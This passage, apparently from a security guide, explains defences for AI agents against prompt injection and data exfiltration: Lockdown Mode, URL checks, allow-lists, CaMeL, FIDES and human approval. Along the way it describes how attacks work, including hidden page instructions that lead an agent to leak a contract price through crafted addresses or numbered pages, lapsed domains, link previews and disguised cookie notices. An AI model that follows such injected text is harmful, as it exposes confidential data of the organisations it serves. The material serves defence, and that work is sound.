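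With the setting on, ChatGPT reads web pages only from a cache, a store of copies inside OpenAI's own network. Suppose a hostile page tells the model to open an address that contains the contract price. Even if the model follows that instruction, ChatGPT only looks for the address in the cache and sends no request to the attacker's server.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, listed these effects in late October 2026:

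| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, which may be missing or out of date |
| Images | May not appear in ordinary answers; ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports | Off |
| Agent mode, which operates websites | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace | No network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
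| Memory and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

The workspace agents described earlier are not on the list, so an administrator would need to test whether the setting covers them. People with personal accounts can also turn the setting off for a single chat.

Data can still leave through apps, which connect ChatGPT to services such as email and file storage. On personal and self-managed Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks both live connections to outside services and changes made through apps when they conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app, and administrators decide which apps and actions to allow.

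OpenAI advises these administrators against untrusted apps, and against letting even a trusted app write or change anything if an attacker might see the result. For example, an agent that can comment on a shared project could disclose a contract term to a guest who reads the comments. A read-only app is less useful for sending data out, but it can supply the data an attacker wants. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", and names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

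Lockdown Mode also doesn't keep injected text out of the prompt, because a cached copy of a hostile page contains the same hidden passage as the original. The passage could contain an instruction to describe a 12-month notice period as normal. The contract would stay private, but the employee might advise her company to accept a bad term.

### Checking the exact address

For ordinary browsing, OpenAI uses a less restrictive check. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a separate crawler that records the addresses of public pages and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if the crawler has recorded that exact address. An address with a contract price added to the end would normally fail this check. When an address fails, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user that the link may contain information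 from the conversation.

This keeps most of the public web available, but the agent's choice of page can still reveal information. An attacker could publish 1,000 pages numbered 000 to 999 and wait for the crawler to record them. If they then used injected text to get the agent to open page 420, they would learn that the contract price was 4.20 million. The Memory Heist worked in a similar way, one letter at a time.

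Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in one session. Either change would prevent an attacker from reusing one page for every letter "e", although some data could still escape, according to the post. Neither would prevent an attacker from using the numbered pages, which need only one request. Cached browsing would prevent this because the attacker would never see which page the agent read.

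### Allow-lists and their gaps

An agent that needs only a few outside services can have a much simpler rule, an allow-list of the services it may contact. This is a form of egress control, a limit enforced outside the model on where an agent's outgoing requests may go. In the laboratory tests described earlier, an allow-list blocked every attempt to reach the attacker's server.

In Maiti's design, software development agents may contact Anthropic's model service, GitHub and a project-management service. Operations agents may contact Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. These agents can't open ordinary web pages, so they couldn't do the research agent's work. Even these short lists must be updated when the numerical addresses behind a site's name change.

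OpenAI offers a similar control in Codex. The settings page it published in February 2026 has a switch for internet access, an allow-list, a box for extra sites and a choice of which HTTP methods (types of request) the agent may use. Allowing only requests that fetch pages would prevent ordinary form submissions, but the agent could still send data out in the address of a page it requests. OpenAI marks internet access in Codex as an "Elevated Risk".

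An allow-list can fail even when the network software enforces it correctly:

| Gap | What can happen | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted site accepts material from anyone | The agent puts data where an attacker can read it | Permit only the organisation's own account or area |
| A permitted site redirects visitors | The request continues to an attacker's site | Check every address in the chain |
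| A permitted domain's registration lapses | An attacker registers it and receives the data | Monitor renewals and remove unused domains |
| Another program makes the request | A browser or chat program contacts the attacker | Block outside images and link previews |
| The agent can run system commands | It goes around a list that covers only its browser | Apply the list to the whole machine |

Google's coding tool Antigravity had the first of these gaps. According to Willison's account of PromptArmor's attack on it, its default list of sites approved for browsing included one where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. An attacker could therefore collect data through an approved site. ForcedLeak exploited a lapsed domain.

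The GitHub entry in Maiti's list might create the same problem, because an attacker can have a GitHub account too. The program that holds the company's keys would not help if the agent could contact GitHub directly with a key from the attacker. The attack on Claude Cowork used an approved service in this way. A safer arrangement would force all traffic through the key-holding program and have it reject any key that isn't the company's.

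Link previews are easy to overlook because the chat program sends the request. PromptArmor notes that this can happen as soon as the agent replies. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, warns that a shell (a tool for running system commands) with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls.

In the healthcare paper, practice lagged behind the design. The abstract describes the allow-lists as part of a deployed architecture, but the progress table lists them, and the separate program for keys, as the target of a migration. The company's latest machines, from March 2026, had DNS filtering, which can block unwanted site names but does not limit an agent to approved ones. Maiti reports no attack that the allow-lists stopped.

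### Keeping web text away from the planner

The research agent needs pages from sites that nobody can list in advance, so its designers could instead divide it into a planner and a reader. Rahman and Kim did this in the test described earlier, basing their version on CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as having a planner that works only from the user's request and a reader that has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every tool call.

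Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her manager. The plan is to fetch the page, have the reading model summarise it, and send the summary to the manager. Hidden text on the page can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that emails the attacker. If the plan had to take the recipient's address from a document, an attacker might change that address. The interpreter would have a record that the address came from an untrusted document and could refuse to send the email.

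These checks are useful even when an agent already runs in a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, injected text can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. It also notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python, which makes it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information can go.

Estimates of how much such designs reduce an agent's usefulness vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, with comparable task performance. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL and similar designs reduce task completion by up to 30%. They argue that earlier tests exaggerated the loss because the protected agents could not ask a person for permission,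 while the unprotected ones could do anything.

Planning in advance limits an agent more when each step depends on what it has just seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner couldn't look at the screen, so it had to prepare for every likely situation in advance. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

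The researchers also found a way to mislead these agents without adding steps to the plan. Most plans included closing cookie notices, so an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules about where data may go, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

### Tracking where data came from

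*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that labels data and checks the labels before the agent acts. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a memo, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either source is untrusted, the summary is also untrusted.

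Suppose the research agent has read a contract. Opening a web page would send a request to the site's owner, who isn't among the contract's permitted readers, so a strict rule would block the request. The agent could do its web research first and read the contract afterwards, but then it couldn't use the contract to decide what to search for.

A looser rule allows outgoing requests if no untrusted content has influenced the decision to make them. Kolluri and colleagues used this option in their tests. The rule stops an injected instruction from sending out the contract, but an agent that had read only the contract could still type its price into a search engine. An organisation worried about careless searches therefore needs the strict rule.

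FIDES can also hide untrusted text from its planner, which sees only a placeholder. A separate model without tools reads the text and can return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker might make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain new instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which had 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules switched on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

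| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered much of the loss in three of the four groups, and a stronger reasoning model did even better. The perfect security result is harder to generalise because the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An organisation has to choose its labels without knowing where attackers will put their text.

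The labels also don't cover everything an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent opens one page for a long notice period and another for a short one, its choice reveals which kind the contract has. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a rule that prevented all such inferences would block too many useful actions.

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the software treats its contents as trusted and public, so an unlabelled contracts database would get no protection. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be stricter.

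Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published in June, describes a similar experiment, which doesn't yet cover all tools, in GitHub's command-line coding agent. In another example, with no attacker, Alex asks an agent to answer his email, which includes sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures. Only Alex may read a reply based on both messages, so the software doesn't let the agent send it to Marco without asking.

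Checks outside the model can also help when an outsider persuades an agent through ordinary requests. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who creates a shared page with a blank section for the assistant to complete. The assistant treats this as teamwork and fills in someone's medical diagnosis. In another attack, a list mixes true and false entries, and the assistant reveals the true ones by refusing to delete them.

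Three attacks of this kind extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items from an assistant whose instructions set out a detailed consent procedure. FlowSeal, a system built by Shim and colleagues, checks everything the assistant writes or shares against protected records, and it kept leaks between 0% and 3.3% across all their tests. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best competing defence. FlowSeal still uses a model to compare drafts with the records, and its developers did not design it to stop prompt injection.

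Label tracking takes extra time and computing. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods slow agents substantially, and that many of these systems leave the decision to a person when an action breaks a rule.

### Asking a person

Human approval can stop a harmful action that every other measure has missed, if the person reads the request carefully and understands it. When requests are frequent, people get used to them and are more likely to approve them without much thought, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

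The researchers measured how many approvals different designs would need on AgentDojo. The ordinary agent asked before every action with consequences, while the others asked only when an action would break a label rule. Prudentia, the researchers' own design, also tells the planner about the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini model, averaged over five runs.

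| Design | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The study counted requests but did not test how well people answered them. It assumed that a person would stop every action caused by an attack, but fatigue makes that doubtful.

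Prudentia can also ask a person to approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, the person can approve the email once instead of approving each task. But if the person overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted too.

The employee can judge a request more easily if it states what will be sent and where. She could notice the problem in "Send 'Arden Scanners largest shareholders' to an outside search company?" but would learn very little from "Allow web search?" OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected data and the destination. It also warns that approving an outgoing message doesn't prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

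### Redesigning the research agent

The research agent could originally read confidential contracts, search the web and open any page. The following changes remove this dangerous combination one step at a time.

| Change | What it blocks | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load only the contract that the employee selects | Theft of other contracts | Compare terms across all suppliers |
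| 2. Remove names and prices from that copy | Leaks of those details | Judge whether the price is fair |
| 3. Replace live browsing with cached pages | Requests to an attacker's server | Read a page published today |
| 4. Block outside images and link previews in answers | Requests by the browser or chat program | Show charts from websites |
| 5. Split the agent into a web reader and a contract reader | Direct contact between hostile pages and the contract | Follow up a web result using the contract's wording |
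| 6. Let the two parts exchange only fixed fields | Hidden instructions, and contract text in searches | Answer "What is unusual about this clause?" |
| 7. Ask a person before any exception | Automatic exceptions to these limits | Handle unusual requests overnight |

Suppose an employee again asks whether a contract's notice period is normal. The contract reader finds "90 days". Ordinary software then chooses the question "What is the usual notice period in supply contracts?" from a fixed list and sends it to the web reader. The web reader returns a minimum and a maximum number of days, and the software compares them with the contract. It also shows the employee the page addresses as plain text, without passing them to the contract reader.

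A hostile page can still make the web reader return "365 days" as the answer. This would mislead the employee but would not send the contract to the attacker. She could open the listed sources herself before relying on the answer.

After the sixth change, the organisation could restore live browsing, because the web reader would receive only a standard question and have no contract text to send. Cached pages would still be useful when the question itself is secret. For example, Northgate's search for merger rules would suggest a takeover even if the web reader had never seen the draft agreement. For such work, Northgate would need a cache whose operator it trusts, or an employee who researches the matter without the agent.

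OpenAI's enterprise guide suggests asking what an agent can reach and what is the most serious action it can complete without someone else's approval. The original research agent could reach every contract and send any of them to a stranger. After these changes, it can reach only one edited contract, and the worst result of a hostile page is probably an incorrect figure. The organisation would have to repeat the assessment whenever a tool changed, because an update can add write access to a read-only connection.

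The guide also warns that controls that make legitimate work hard can push people towards less governed tools. An employee who needs an opinion on an unusual clause by five o'clock might paste the whole contract into a personal chatbot account, where none of these seven changes would apply.
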